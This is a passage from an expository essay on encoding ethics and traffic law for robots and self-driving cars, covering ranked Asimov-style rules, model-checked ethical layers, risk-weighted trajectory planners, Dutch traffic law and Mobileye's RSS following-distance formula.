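The safety formula gives about 0.08 at the dangerous table, 0.5 at 25 centimetres from it and 0.92 at half a metre. If the human's safety was 0.75 or less, which means within about 36 centimetres of the table, that figure alone determined the option's score. Otherwise the program added the robot's own safety to a term for obeying orders, which was large enough to outweigh any gain in the robot's safety. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the formula's constants arbitrarily and report that other values gave similar results.

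They ran the same code in all four experiments:

| Dangerous table | Order to the robot | The "human" | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | None | Stays put | Abandoned its original goal, B, and went to A |
| B | "Go to location B" | Stays put | Went to B |
| A | None | Walks towards A | Blocked its path, then went to B |
| A | "Go to location B" | Walks towards A | Blocked its path, then went to B |

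In the rescue where it had no order, the robot went closer to the danger than the "human" it was protecting. In the last experiment, it postponed its order and carried it out once the danger had passed. These results count against the sweeping claim that strict rules ignore context. Asimov's laws mention very few facts, but a robot can still respond to its circumstances if a simulator predicts the result of each action and the robot uses the laws only to rank those results.

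The circumstances were very simple, however. There was one "human", the researchers had labelled the danger, and the simulator predicted that people would walk in a straight line towards whatever they were looking at. Vanderelst and Winfield describe their method as consequentialist and contrast it with checking actions against logical rules, so we can learn little from its success about programs that forbid an action regardless of its results.

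Vanderelst and Winfield kept the robot from switching needlessly between options by having the ethical layer impose the best option only if it scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best. A similar margin might have prevented the hesitation of 2014, if the program had required a new rescue to outscore the one already under way by that margin. The four experiments did not test this because none included a second person in danger.

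### What a proof about the laws guarantees

A few successful runs cannot show that a robot will always rank its options correctly. Dennis and colleagues therefore rewrote the 2014 program so that they could use model checking, in which software tests whether a stated property holds in every possible execution of a program. Their version puts human welfare strictly before the robot's. It keeps only the actions that are best for humans, then uses the robot's welfare to choose among them.

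They tested this ranking independently of any particular environment by giving the program four actions. Each action could lead to any combination of four bad outcomes: a human falling into the hole, the robot falling into the hole, a human having a collision, or the robot having a collision. This gave 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 cases in all. In every case, the program chose an action that it predicted would put a human in the hole only when it predicted the same for all the other actions.

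Before that, Dennis and colleagues had tried an earlier version of the program on a 5-by-5 grid with a hole in the middle and two humans who might wander towards it. They could not prove that both humans would stay out of the hole. One never fell in, but the other did about 72% of the time. The robot's first move took it to a far corner, near its goal, before it could detect that anyone was in danger, and this left the hole between it and the second human. The program had ranked the actions correctly at each step, but it looked only one action ahead, so it could not detect that a harmless move would make a later rescue impossible.

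They acknowledge that their ranking treats an outcome as equally bad in every context. Any harm to a human counts as worse than any harm to the robot, so the robot could not come slightly too close to someone even to escape its own destruction.

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues combined the simulator with an ethical layer that people could inspect and verify. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics*, explain that this work used Asimov's laws as a "test code of ethics", despite their obvious shortcomings. The laws are useful for this because they are short and have a clear order. Under each law, either of two tasks may be better, or they may be equal, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 cases. The model checker examined all of these and the larger number of cases with three tasks. It confirmed that the agent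 chose a task that broke the Third Law only if every alternative broke the First or Second.

The proof guarantees that the agent ranks its options as the laws require, given the predictions it receives. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a person will stop at the edge of a hole, the agent can rank its options correctly and still let her fall. Bremner and colleagues also had to assume certain facts about the world, for example that if one position is closer to a danger than a second, and the second is closer than a third, then the first is closer than the third. Unlike assumptions about how people will move, that one is safe.

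A program can also work correctly but have the wrong rules. Dennis and Fisher describe a model of a smart home that used the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids using a bad means to a good end. The designers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. When a fire broke out in the dark, people needed the lights to find their way out, but switching them on counted as a bad means to a good end, so the program ruled out the evacuation. A program that added up the values would have reached +9 and evacuated the house.

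This case comes closest of those here to satisfying the five steps of the context claim, although the house and the fire were simulated. The rule did not account for how small the bad effect was, even though this mattered and the program had it as a number. Obeying the rule would have left people in a burning house. The failure is also a drafting fault. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a side effect of having the lights on, which would make the evacuation permissible. But they missed the problem in a system they had built themselves, and they argue that the people who approve such a system's values could easily miss it too.

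They therefore recommend checking particular scenarios as well as the ranking. They tried to verify that the smart home would evacuate in every fire, by day or night. In a separate model, they checked that an uncrewed aircraft making an emergency landing would use a public road only if no empty field was available. These checks can expose a bad rule before anyone relies on it, but only if somebody thinks of the right scenario.

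## The objection applied to self-driving cars, and risk as a replacement, 2013–2023

Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, knew of no published work on how a self-driving car should behave when it cannot avoid a crash, so he turned to machine ethics. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014), he replaced "robot" with "automated vehicle" in Asimov's laws and read them literally. Sudden braking can give passengers whiplash, so a car forbidden to injure a human being might not brake even to avoid a collision. Leaving the driveway carries some risk of hurting someone, so the car might not shift into gear.

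The whiplash example, in which the First Law forbids hard braking because it could injure passengers, relies on only half of the law. A car that fails to brake and hits a wall breaks the other half, which forbids allowing harm through inaction, and the law ranks neither half above the other. A drafter can fix this by adding that when every option injures somebody, the car must choose the least serious injury. Drafters can easily foresee that hard braking jolts people, so the example is an objection to crude wording rather than to rules in general.

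The driveway is a better example, because no ban on all risk of injury can suit a car. The First Law doesn't specify how likely an injury must be before the ban applies. If any chance counts, the car can never move, but if only certainty counts, it may drive towards a crowd until it can no longer stop. Whoever writes the rule has to choose a probability between these extremes, and the car must estimate probabilities to apply it, which Asimov's laws never mention. The example therefore shows that absolute rules against risk fail, but not that a rule limiting risk would.

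*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2014) added a more realistic case, in which some drivers approach a queue of stopped cars at speed and swerve into a turning lane at the last moment. Until they swerve, this looks like the start of a rear-end crash. Researchers who had fitted ordinary cars with sensors had to check videos of the drivers' faces for signs of alarm to tell the difference. A self-driving car that had to guarantee its own safety would need to dodge many such drivers every day, which Goodall considered impractical and dangerous. The problem is the guarantee itself, not its wording, because it treats an unlikely threat in the same way as a likely one.

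Goodall objected to rules as a complete system of ethics. He thought it fairly futile to keep adding them, since cars will keep encountering freak accidents and new road designs. His own proposal still begins with rules, under which a car would choose injury over death and property damage over injury, and would protect vulnerable road users first. If the rules conflicted or didn't cover a situation, the car would brake and evade. Later, a neural network trained on human judgments could handle the situations the rules don't cover, within limits set by the rules.

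### Ranked rules for a car

The Stanford engineers Gerdes and Thornton then wrote a set of rules that a car could follow. Their chapter, *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016, first published in 2015), notes that control engineering already has counterparts to the two main ethical outlooks, with cost functions corresponding to consequentialism and constraints to deontology.

For ordinary steering, a cost function works well. The planner compares possible paths and picks the one with the lowest value of

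J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

where e(i) is how far the car strays from the desired path at moment i, and δ is the steering angle. The weights C₁ and C₂ are the designer's choice. Raising C₂ makes the steering gentler, but the car strays further from its path.

Collisions are harder to handle with a soft cost, which is a penalty the planner may accept if the alternatives carry larger ones. A designer could penalize hitting a pedestrian a million times as heavily as jerking the wheel, but Gerdes and Thornton warn that such lopsided penalties can produce rapidly changing commands or extreme actions. They prefer a hard constraint, a limit the planner may never cross, which rejects every path that hits a pedestrian, however smooth the steering.

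They proposed three constraints in the style of Asimov:

1. The car should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding that collision would break the first rule.
3. It should not collide with any other object, unless avoiding that collision would break the first or second rule.

The rules don't mention "harm", so a car can apply them without predicting injuries. It only has to sort objects into categories, which sensors could already do, though with mistakes. The rules also drop Asimov's duty to rescue, so the car need not intervene in an accident that would otherwise not involve it. The rules therefore avoid most of the predictions about people that had troubled the students in Bergen. Gerdes and Thornton accepted that the car might sometimes wreck valuable property to spare a pedestrian a minor injury. They thought people might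 tolerate that in exchange for a car clearly designed to respect human life.

When no path satisfies all the constraints, the planner replaces them with very large penalties, larger for the rules higher on the list, and looks for the path with the smallest total. This only approximates a strict priority order. If the penalty is 1,000,000 for hitting a pedestrian and 1,000 for hitting a vehicle, the planner would hit up to 999 vehicles to avoid hitting one pedestrian. No crash involves that many vehicles, so the ranking holds in practice. With penalties of 3 and 1, it would fail in an ordinary pile-up, because the planner would hit a pedestrian to avoid hitting four vehicles.

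### A van beside a solid line

Gerdes and Thornton considered adding traffic law as a fourth rule, below the other three, but decided it fit better as a cost. Human drivers treat it that way when they roll through stop signs or cross a double yellow line to get round a double-parked car. They simulated a car on a two-lane road with an obstacle in its lane. When both lane boundaries were hard constraints, the car stopped and stayed there, adding to the obstruction for traffic behind it. When the boundaries were soft costs, the car could pass on the left or use the shoulder.

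Suppose that a delivery van blocks the lane beside a solid centre line. If the line is a hard constraint, the car waits for as long as the van stays, which is forever if the driver has abandoned it. Now let crossing the line cost 10 and each minute of delay cost 1. A wait of t minutes costs t, so crossing pays when

t > 10.

A car that predicts the van will stay for half an hour should therefore cross at once, because the penalty is 10 for crossing and 30 for waiting. If it predicts that the driver will return in three minutes, it should wait. If it cannot predict the delay, it can wait ten minutes and then cross, which limits the total penalty to 20, twice the penalty with perfect foresight.

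Neither number depends on oncoming traffic. The car would cross after ten minutes whether the road ahead was straight and empty or disappeared round a bend. One repair is to add the expected cost of a crash. If p is the probability of a head-on collision and a collision costs 10,000, crossing pays when

t > 10 + 10,000p.

The car waits 11 minutes when the risk is one in 10,000 and 110 minutes when it is 1%, then proceeds even though the risk has not changed. The penalty for delay has no upper limit, so it eventually outweighs any risk.

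Gerdes and Thornton avoid this by assigning a penalty to crossing the line but making collision avoidance a constraint, so their car may cross only if no traffic is coming. But the constraint covers only vehicles that the car has detected, and on a blind bend it may detect none. They therefore recommend keeping the penalty for crossing high where visibility is poor, and using the shoulder instead if that is safe. Somebody has to anticipate the bend and account for it in the penalties, much as the drafter of a rule would have to write an exception.

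The two numbers leave out other facts. If five cars are queuing behind, each minute of delay counts as 6 instead of 1, and crossing becomes the better choice after 1 minute and 40 seconds. A pedestrian may step out from in front of the van, or the van's driver may already be walking back to it.

Goodall describes a similar case, from the philosopher Patrick Lin, in which a fallen branch blocks the lane beside a double yellow line. He points out that a legal exception for such cases would need definitions of "obstruction" and "safe" that work for a car whose sensor data is never completely certain. The soft cost has the same problem, since the car must still recognise that the van is parked and not waiting in traffic.

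*Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred artificial intelligence (HAI), rejects weighing traffic violations against other aims, such as avoiding delay. It argues that a self-driving car should break the law only when it must to avoid a collision. No amount of delay would then justify crossing the centre line, but the car could swerve over it to miss a cyclist if nothing was coming. This policy is more predictable, and it leaves nobody stranded where the law lets drivers pass an obstruction.

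### Where the objection comes from

By 2021 the complaint about strict rules had become a standard step in arguments for other methods. Geisslinger and colleagues, for example, wrote that rule-based approaches ignore context, such as how likely present and future conditions are, so a car may do something dangerous to obey its strict rules. They added that rules can conflict, that a designer must cover every unusual case in advance, and that people may not accept such cars. They granted that rules are easy to program and explain.

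They cite Loh's 2017 German-language article on robot ethics as a young field for the claim that rules ignore context. They cite Karnouskos's 2020 article on the acceptance of self-driving cars for the claim that moral obligations depend on context, which they connect with public acceptance. For the claim that such a car would be dangerous, they rely instead on Goodall's *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016), which offers a thought experiment rather than a test or a crash report.

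Goodall's example is aimed at Gerdes and Thornton's ranking. A car is about to hit another vehicle. It could brake and accept a crash at low speed, or accelerate and have a 1% chance of avoiding the crash altogether. A car that put avoiding collisions first might accelerate. To see how bad that could be, suppose that the low-speed crash does 0.1 units of harm and the high-speed crash does 0.8. Braking then has an expected harm of 0.1, while accelerating has

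0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792,

nearly eight times as much. But if the car considers only the chance of a collision, 99% is better than 100%.

It isn't clear that Gerdes and Thornton's planner would do this, because they don't explain how their constraints treat a path that will probably, but not certainly, end in a collision. A planner that used only the single most likely prediction would classify both paths as failures and choose the one with the smaller penalty. If the penalties depended only on the type of object hit, the planner would not favor the gentler crash. Goodall therefore found a real gap, but whether the car would accelerate depends on details of the software.

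Goodall's example satisfies three of the five steps of the context claim: the ranking omits severity, severity matters, and the car could have estimated it at least roughly from its own speed. It doesn't establish the other two, because whether the car obeys the ranking depends on its program, and the harm is hypothetical. The remedy is also a short rule: "If no path is likely to avoid a collision, brake as hard as possible." Goodall warns only against rules used without "some consideration" of probability and uncertainty, and a rule can mention both.

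Goodall also argued that rules may conflict and leave a car with no recommended action, making it stop abruptly on a fast road, whereas a risk calculation always produces a recommendation. He cites the robot Speedy's circling in "Runaround", although Speedy was weighing his laws instead of ranking them. The objection also doesn't apply to Gerdes and Thornton's planner, which turns constraints into penalties when it cannot satisfy them all.

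A German survey provides some support for the claim about acceptance. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) showed people a self-driving car between two other road users and let them move it sideways through 99 positions. The middle position gave the lowest chance of a collision, and any collision would kill everyone involved. Of 4,104 people, 1,807 answered both control questions correctly and took part. On average, they moved the car roughly two positions away from the fuller vehicle for each extra passenger it carried, and they did much the same when they imagined riding in the self-driving car. They also gave cyclists slightly more room.

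A rule that counted only collisions would ignore some of these people's preferences. But the shift was small, and people may choose differently on a real road. A car also could not easily apply those preferences, because it usually cannot detect how many people are in the vehicle beside it.

### Three ways to share risk

Geisslinger and colleagues proposed to replace the choice between rules with a calculation of who bears how much risk. When a car drives between a lorry and a cyclist, moving towards the cyclist increases the cyclist's risk, and moving towards the lorry increases the passengers' risk. They apply the usual definition of risk to each person on each planned path, or trajectory:

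R = p × H,

where p is the probability of a collision and H is the estimated harm on a scale from 0 to 1.

They then took three principles from the philosophy of risk and wrote each as a cost that the car should minimise:

- Total risk, which they call the Bayes principle: J_B = Σ R_i, the sum of everybody's risks.
- Equality: J_E = Σ |R_i − R_j|, the sum of the differences between each pair of people.
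- Worst-case harm, which they call the maximin principle: J_M = max H_i, the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely.

These principles can disagree. Imagine that a self-driving car comes up behind a wobbling cyclist while a van follows close behind. The car can overtake at speed, or it can brake hard and risk the van running into it. Leaving out the van driver, and with invented figures, the costs might be:

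| | Overtake | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 1% × 0.8 = 0.008 | 1% × 0.5 = 0.005 |
| Passenger's risk | 1% × 0.1 = 0.001 | 2% × 0.3 = 0.006 |
| Total risk | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| Inequality | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Worst-case harm | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Total risk favours overtaking, while equality and worst-case harm both favour braking.

Geisslinger and colleagues gave their own examples of how each principle can fail. If a car must either kill one person (a harm of 1) or injure five (a harm of 0.2 each), the total risk is 1 in both cases, so the principle of total risk gives no reason to prefer either. The equality principle fails when two people will certainly die on one path, while on the other path one of them has a 1% chance of a harm of 0.01 and the other is safe. It favors the path with two deaths, because the difference in risk between the two people is 0 there and 0.0001 on the other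 path.

The principle of minimising the worst-case harm fails when it ignores probability. On one path, a single person has a 1% chance of dying, which counts as a harm of 1, and a crowd is safe. On the other, that person and everyone in the crowd will certainly suffer a harm of 0.99. The principle chooses the second path, however large the crowd, because 0.99 is less than 1. Geisslinger and colleagues had criticised strict rules for also ignoring probability.

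Their solution is to combine the three in a weighted sum:

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M.

A discount factor also gives imminent risks more weight than distant ones, since the car has more time to avoid a distant one. Any substantial weight on total risk prevents the worst results. For example, it rules out an option with two certain deaths, which has a total risk of 2, when the alternative has a total risk of 0.0001.

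In less extreme cases, the weights decide. With all three weights at 1, overtaking the cyclist costs 0.816 and braking costs 0.512, so the car brakes. Nearly all of that difference comes from worst-case harm, because the formula never multiplies it by a small probability as it does the other two terms. Equal weights therefore do not give the principles equal influence. If the designer sets the weight on equality to 0, the car overtakes when

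0.3w_M < 0.002w_B,

which means when the weight on worst-case harm is less than 1/150 of the weight on total risk. A weight of 1/140 would make it brake. Geisslinger and colleagues left the choice of weights to future research, and left open whether every car should have the same ones or owners should choose their own.

### The planner that followed

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned this framework into open-source software. The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2023. At each time step, the planner goes through four stages:

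1. It generates many possible trajectories and estimates the risk to every road user on each.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity, partly according to whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk.
3. It calculates the cost of each trajectory in the highest level available.
4. It carries out the cheapest one and starts again.

To estimate harm, the planner first works out how suddenly a collision would change each party's speed. For road user A hitting road user B, this is

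Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α),

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. If a 1.5-tonne car and a 13.5-tonne lorry meet head-on, each at 10 metres per second, the car's speed changes by 18 metres per second and the lorry's by 2. The planner converts that change into a number between 0 and 1, using American crash records of how often people were seriously injured. It makes separate estimates for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. Its designers deliberately left out age, sex and damage to property.

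The maximum acceptable risk works as a rule. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it and the car can stay behind, the car must stay behind, however much time it loses. If no valid trajectory exists, the planner ignores comfort and progress and only minimises risk. Like Gerdes and Thornton's design, the planner therefore has a limit that it may cross only when it has no alternative, and it gives safety strict priority over convenience. The limit cannot be zero, because driving would then be impossible. Geisslinger and colleagues suggest the safety of human drivers as a first guide to setting it, but expect people to demand more from a machine.

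They also added a fourth principle, responsibility. If a pedestrian breaks a traffic rule and runs in front of the car, the planner may discount part, but never all, of that pedestrian's risk in the total. One purpose is to discourage people from relying on the car to stop when they step into the road. Goodall had argued in 2014 that a car should also protect people who are at fault. The discount is especially troubling for children. If the planner ignores age when it assigns responsibility, as it does when it estimates harm, a child chasing a ball could lose as much protection as an adult who crossed recklessly.

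Geisslinger and colleagues analysed the principles in 2,000 scenarios and report that planning selfishly, to protect the car's own passengers, can leave weaker road users at higher risk. This is a good reason to count everyone's risk. It doesn't show that weighing risks is safer than following good rules, because a selfish planner isn't a rule-based one, and Gerdes and Thornton's ranking already puts pedestrians and cyclists first.

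Later researchers have reused and criticised the principles. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) builds the same three into the costs a driving program learns from, and contrasts this "ethical" mode with a "selfish" one that considers only the car's own risk. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object that an earlier planner with four ethical principles, evidently this one, estimates risk only from the car's point of view. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in may have calculated that it has room, but the other driver cannot be sure of that. They also say the planner ignores unequal severity in a collision. That criticism seems mistaken, since the harm formula gives the car and the lorry very different results.

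Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 scenarios with three kinds of planner. One minimised risk from the car's perspective, one from the perspectives of other road users, and one averaged the two. Compared with the first, the averaging planner reduced each other road user's risk score by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's by 7.5% to 8.7%. The planner that minimised only other road users' risk did worst overall, because it put so much risk on the car.

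At a T-junction, the self-regarding planner turned left before another vehicle arrived, while the other two planners let that vehicle pass. When the car had to merge, the averaging planner took a narrow gap if other drivers could easily predict its movements. Otherwise, it slowed down and used a larger one. The calculation therefore responded to context that a rule about gap size would leave out.

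These are simulated risk scores, not crash counts, and comparing combined scores favors a planner designed to lower them. The other vehicles didn't react to the car, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain those drivers were about it. They also didn't include a planner with ranked rules.

### A formula is also a rule

A defender of rules can reply that a weighted cost function is itself a fixed rule, so the objection that rules ignore context applies to it too. Designers choose which facts the function uses, and it ignores the rest. For example, Geisslinger and colleagues' harm estimate doesn't account for whether the other driver is wearing a seat belt, because the car cannot detect this.

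But a risk estimate does respond by degrees to the facts it includes. If the chance of an oncoming car doubles, so does the estimated risk, while a ban on crossing the line stays the same. The defender is right that every method omits something, but some omissions can be larger or more dangerous than others.

Some facts should be left out of a self-driving car's decisions. Goodall describes a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A planner that minimises harm will steer into the one with the helmet, who is more likely to survive, and so will penalise people for protecting themselves. The simplest remedy is a rule that excludes helmets from the planner's calculation. Germany's ethics commission for automated driving similarly ruled out decisions based on age. Such rules deliberately ignore context that would improve the estimate of harm.

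The claim that omissions in a formula are harder to notice is more persuasive. When a car waits all afternoon behind a van, its passengers can see what has gone wrong. If a formula makes the car drive slightly closer to small cars than to lorries, each journey looks normal. Goodall discusses a Google patent for positioning cars this way, which would presumably make the least severe collision more likely than the worst one. Over millions of miles, lorry drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, without either group having been consulted. In another of his examples, a car keeps a longer distance behind vehicles that do more damage in a crash, so more of its crashes could be with small, cheap cars, whose owners may be poorer.

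Another Google patent lists its risk figures openly, but a reader who doesn't do the sums could easily miss a judgment they contain. In its example, a car has stopped behind a lorry that blocks its view of the traffic light, and it could move left to see better. The patent's method multiplies the size of each possible loss by its probability. Being hit by a vehicle from behind, for instance, has a size of 10,000 and a probability of 0.03%, which gives 3. The four possible collisions add up to 6.5, and losing information from two sensors adds 1.5. If the car plans to turn right, moving left adds another 50 for interfering with the turn. Interfering with the turn therefore counts nearly eight times as much as all four collision risks together, though Goodall notes that the figures are only illustrations.

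He considers such calculations transparent because investigators can retrieve them after a crash and adjust the settings, which is an advantage over a neural network. But investigators look at crashes one at a time, and a small unfairness in the weights appears only across many journeys. Finding it requires simulating many trips and comparing how much risk falls on cyclists, passengers and drivers of small cars. Tolksdorf and colleagues made this comparison for the car and the other road users, and regulators could require it for groups of road users too.

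Engineers have also added degrees of severity to ranked rules. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe "rulebooks", which the company nuTonomy used on its self-driving cars. Each rule scores how badly an outcome violates it, instead of giving a pass or fail. The designer ranks the rules by priority, though some may remain unranked against each other. In Goodall's example, the low-speed crash would score better than the high-speed one under a collision rule based on the force of impact. To also account for the 1% chance of escape, the planner must combine those scores with probabilities. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) combines ranked rules with risk.

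A strict ranking that uses probabilities can still keep the car in the driveway, because if the rule against collisions comes first and every increase in risk counts, staying parked is better than any journey. The designer has to ignore small differences in risk or set an acceptable level below which the lower rules decide. With a limit of a one-in-a-million chance of collision per manoeuvre, the car would leave the driveway, but it might still wait behind the van if it could not see far enough round the bend.

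## Traffic law as a rule set, 2015–2026

A self-driving car also has to follow rules that its designers did not write. Traffic law looks easier to program than most law because drivers have to coordinate within seconds and so need short, concrete rules, but applying those rules can still depend on context. California, for example, forbids driving slowly enough to block the normal flow of traffic, so a speed below the posted limit can still be illegal. In 2015 police there stopped a self-driving Google car for going too slowly. It was doing 24 miles an hour in a 35 zone with a long queue behind it, because Google had limited it to 25 for safety.

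Prakken, who builds computer models of legal reasoning, discusses this case in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (2017). He also goes through Dutch traffic law to find what a programmer would have trouble writing down.

### Where the Dutch rules resist coding

Much of the Dutch code causes no trouble. It is fairly short, rarely changes and hardly ever refers to what a driver intended. Its drafters also kept general rules apart from their exceptions. Drivers must keep as far right as possible, but not in a motorway traffic jam, and they must obey a police officer whatever the other rules require. Prakken shows how to attach the exceptions to the rule:

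- Keep to the right-hand lane if you are on a public road and no exception applies.
- An exception applies if you are on a motorway in a traffic jam.
- An exception applies if an official signals you not to keep right.

An engineer who wants the car to choose the fastest lane in a jam can then see what permits that choice and what would cancel it. The method works like the defeasible rules for the park gate, except that it expresses priorities as conditions.

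The code also settles most conflicts between rules. Traffic lights take priority over priority signs, temporary signs over permanent ones, and police officers' instructions over both lights and signs. If an officer tells a driver to stop in the middle of a junction, the ban on blocking junctions does not apply. The Dutch Supreme Court had to settle one conflict, ruling in 2002 that drivers' duty to give way when reversing, changing lanes or pulling out overrides every other priority rule.

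Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act is harder to program. It forbids anyone to endanger or impede traffic, and because it is part of a statute, it overrides the detailed rules, which are in a lower regulation. Every detailed rule therefore has an unwritten exception for cases where obeying it would cause danger or an obstruction, and no programmer can list all those cases. A car that blocked the road by following every detailed rule would be breaking the law, so its designers could not claim that the law required such rigidity.

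Some of the wording is also vague. A yellow light means stop, unless the car is so close that stopping "is not reasonably possible". Taken literally, the rule to keep as far right as possible would have cars scraping their wheels along the kerb, so it must mean as far right as is reasonable in the traffic.

Other terms are clear to people but hard for a machine to apply. Drivers may not cut through a funeral procession or a military column, and they must give way to people who have difficulty walking. Prakken thought that cars at the time were largely unable to recognise such things. Perception software has improved greatly since then, but a programmer still has to think of funeral processions before the car can treat one differently from any other line of cars.

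A self-driving car must also allow for other people breaking the rules. If a motor vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist in the Netherlands, its owner normally has to pay. Courts almost never excuse the owner when the victim is under 14, even if the child ran into the road without looking. One court remarked that it isn't unusual for cyclists in a city like Amsterdam to ride in the dark without lights. A car that assumed all cyclists had lights because the law requires them would ignore a fact that Dutch judges expect drivers to know.

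Prakken suggested handling vague legal terms by giving the car a policy that complies with them, without having to encode their full meaning. If judges might disagree over whether 25 or 40 metres is a safe gap, a car that always leaves 50 will satisfy them all. He hoped that governments and industry, perhaps with insurers, would agree on such standards. The Google car shows the limits of this approach, because a margin large enough to satisfy the rule on danger may break the rule on obstruction.

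### A yellow light in temporal logic

Engineers can write such policies in temporal logic, which adds symbols for what must hold over time to ordinary logic. In 2020 researchers at the Technical University of Munich published formulas of this kind for German motorways. A program can check a planned or recorded drive against them, moment by moment. The Dutch rule on yellow lights might become

G((yellow ∧ ¬too close) → (¬cross W green))

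where G means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and W means "until, if that ever happens". In words, whenever the light is yellow and the car is not too close to stop, the car must stay behind the line until the light turns green.

If the rule used the more common operator, U, it would also require the light to turn green eventually, so a car at a light stuck on red would break the rule whatever it did. With W, the car complies by waiting forever, as Florida's law requires. To reproduce Pennsylvania's law, the programmer would have to add an exception for a failed detector.

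Each term in the formula also needs a decision that the logic does not supply:

| Term | What somebody still has to decide |
|---|---|
| yellow | Which of several lights governs this lane |
| too close | How hard the car should be prepared to brake |
| cross | Which part of the car counts, and where the line is if the paint has worn away |
| green | Whether a police officer waving the car through has the same effect |

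"Too close" is the term in the formula that depends most on judgment, because it is shorthand for whether stopping is "reasonably possible" and doesn't define that phrase. A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *b* needs a distance of *v*²/2*b* to stop. At 50 kilometres an hour (13.9 metres per second), it needs 32 metres if it brakes at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared and 16 metres if it brakes at 6. A car 25 metres from the line must therefore stop if "reasonably possible" includes the harder braking, but may carry on if it includes only comfortable braking. The answer should also depend on whether the road is wet and whether a lorry is close behind.

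### A formula for following distance

American states mostly tell drivers to leave a "reasonable and prudent" gap to the vehicle in front. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, replaced that phrase with a calculation. Their model, developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, is called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It gives a mathematical form to the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others.

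Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a model whose properties engineers could prove, because they doubted that test drives could show that a car was safe enough. Human driving in the United States causes about one death per million hours. The researchers expected people to demand that machines be a thousand times safer, or one death per billion hours. Testing for that would take around 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. Even then, a car that averaged one fatal crash per billion hours would have about a 37% chance of driving a billion hours without one.

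RSS aims for a car never to cause a crash and to allow for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. It does not promise that the car will never be in a crash, since a car with vehicles on every side can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. The following distance it requires leaves enough room for a bad case, in which the car in front brakes as hard as it can while the car behind keeps accelerating until it responds, and then brakes only moderately. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that this removes the need to estimate what other road users intend. The simulated robot in Bergen got that estimate wrong when it blocked a human who was only walking past the lava.

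The minimum gap is

*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)² / 2*b*ᵣ − *v*ᶠ² / 2*b*ᶠ

where *v*ᵣ and *v*ᶠ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and *a* is its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car is sure to brake at a rate of at least *b*ᵣ, and the front car can brake at no more than *b*ᶠ. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose that both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles an hour. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. It then brakes at 4, while the front car brakes at 8. During the response time the rear car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second. It needs another 55.1 metres to stop, and the front car stops in 25, so the gap must be

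10.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres.

That is roughly the two-second gap that driving instructors recommend. Other assumptions about braking give very different results at the same speed:

| Rear car's braking | Front car's braking | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 13 m |
| 4 | 8 | 40 m |
| 2 | 4 | 70 m |
| 2 | 8 | 95 m |

The rule can therefore take account of context only through its parameters. Suppose the designers have fixed the rear car's braking at 4 metres per second squared, and the car meets ice on which it can manage only 2. It still keeps the 40 metres the rule requires. If the front car, which has better tyres, brakes to a stop at 8, the rear car hits it at nearly 15 metres per second, or 53 kilometres an hour. Whether this is a case of ignored context depends on whether the car had data that indicated ice. If it had a thermometer and a weather report, but its software never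 used them to change the parameter, the designers left out a fact they could have included.

Whoever chooses the braking figures largely determines what the rule does. A cautious choice also has drawbacks, because other drivers will keep moving into a gap of 95 metres and the car will keep dropping back to restore it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to avoid driving so defensive that it confuses people and blocks traffic, and they thought developers should settle the values with regulators early. IEEE 2846, an engineering standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model should make about other road users but leaves the numbers open, so the manufacturer sets them unless a regulator does.

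Once the parameters are set, engineers can check the reasoning rigorously. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the safe distances, with one theorem for cars travelling in the same direction and another for cars approaching each other in the same lane. Approaching cars share responsibility for braking, so the gap must cover the distance both travel while responding and braking. If each is moving at 20 metres per second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the gap must be about 131 metres. A car that crosses the centre line to pass a parked van could use such a figure to decide whether it has room. But the proof holds only if the tyres have enough grip for the car to brake as hard as the formula assumes.

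### Rules that a car can break a little

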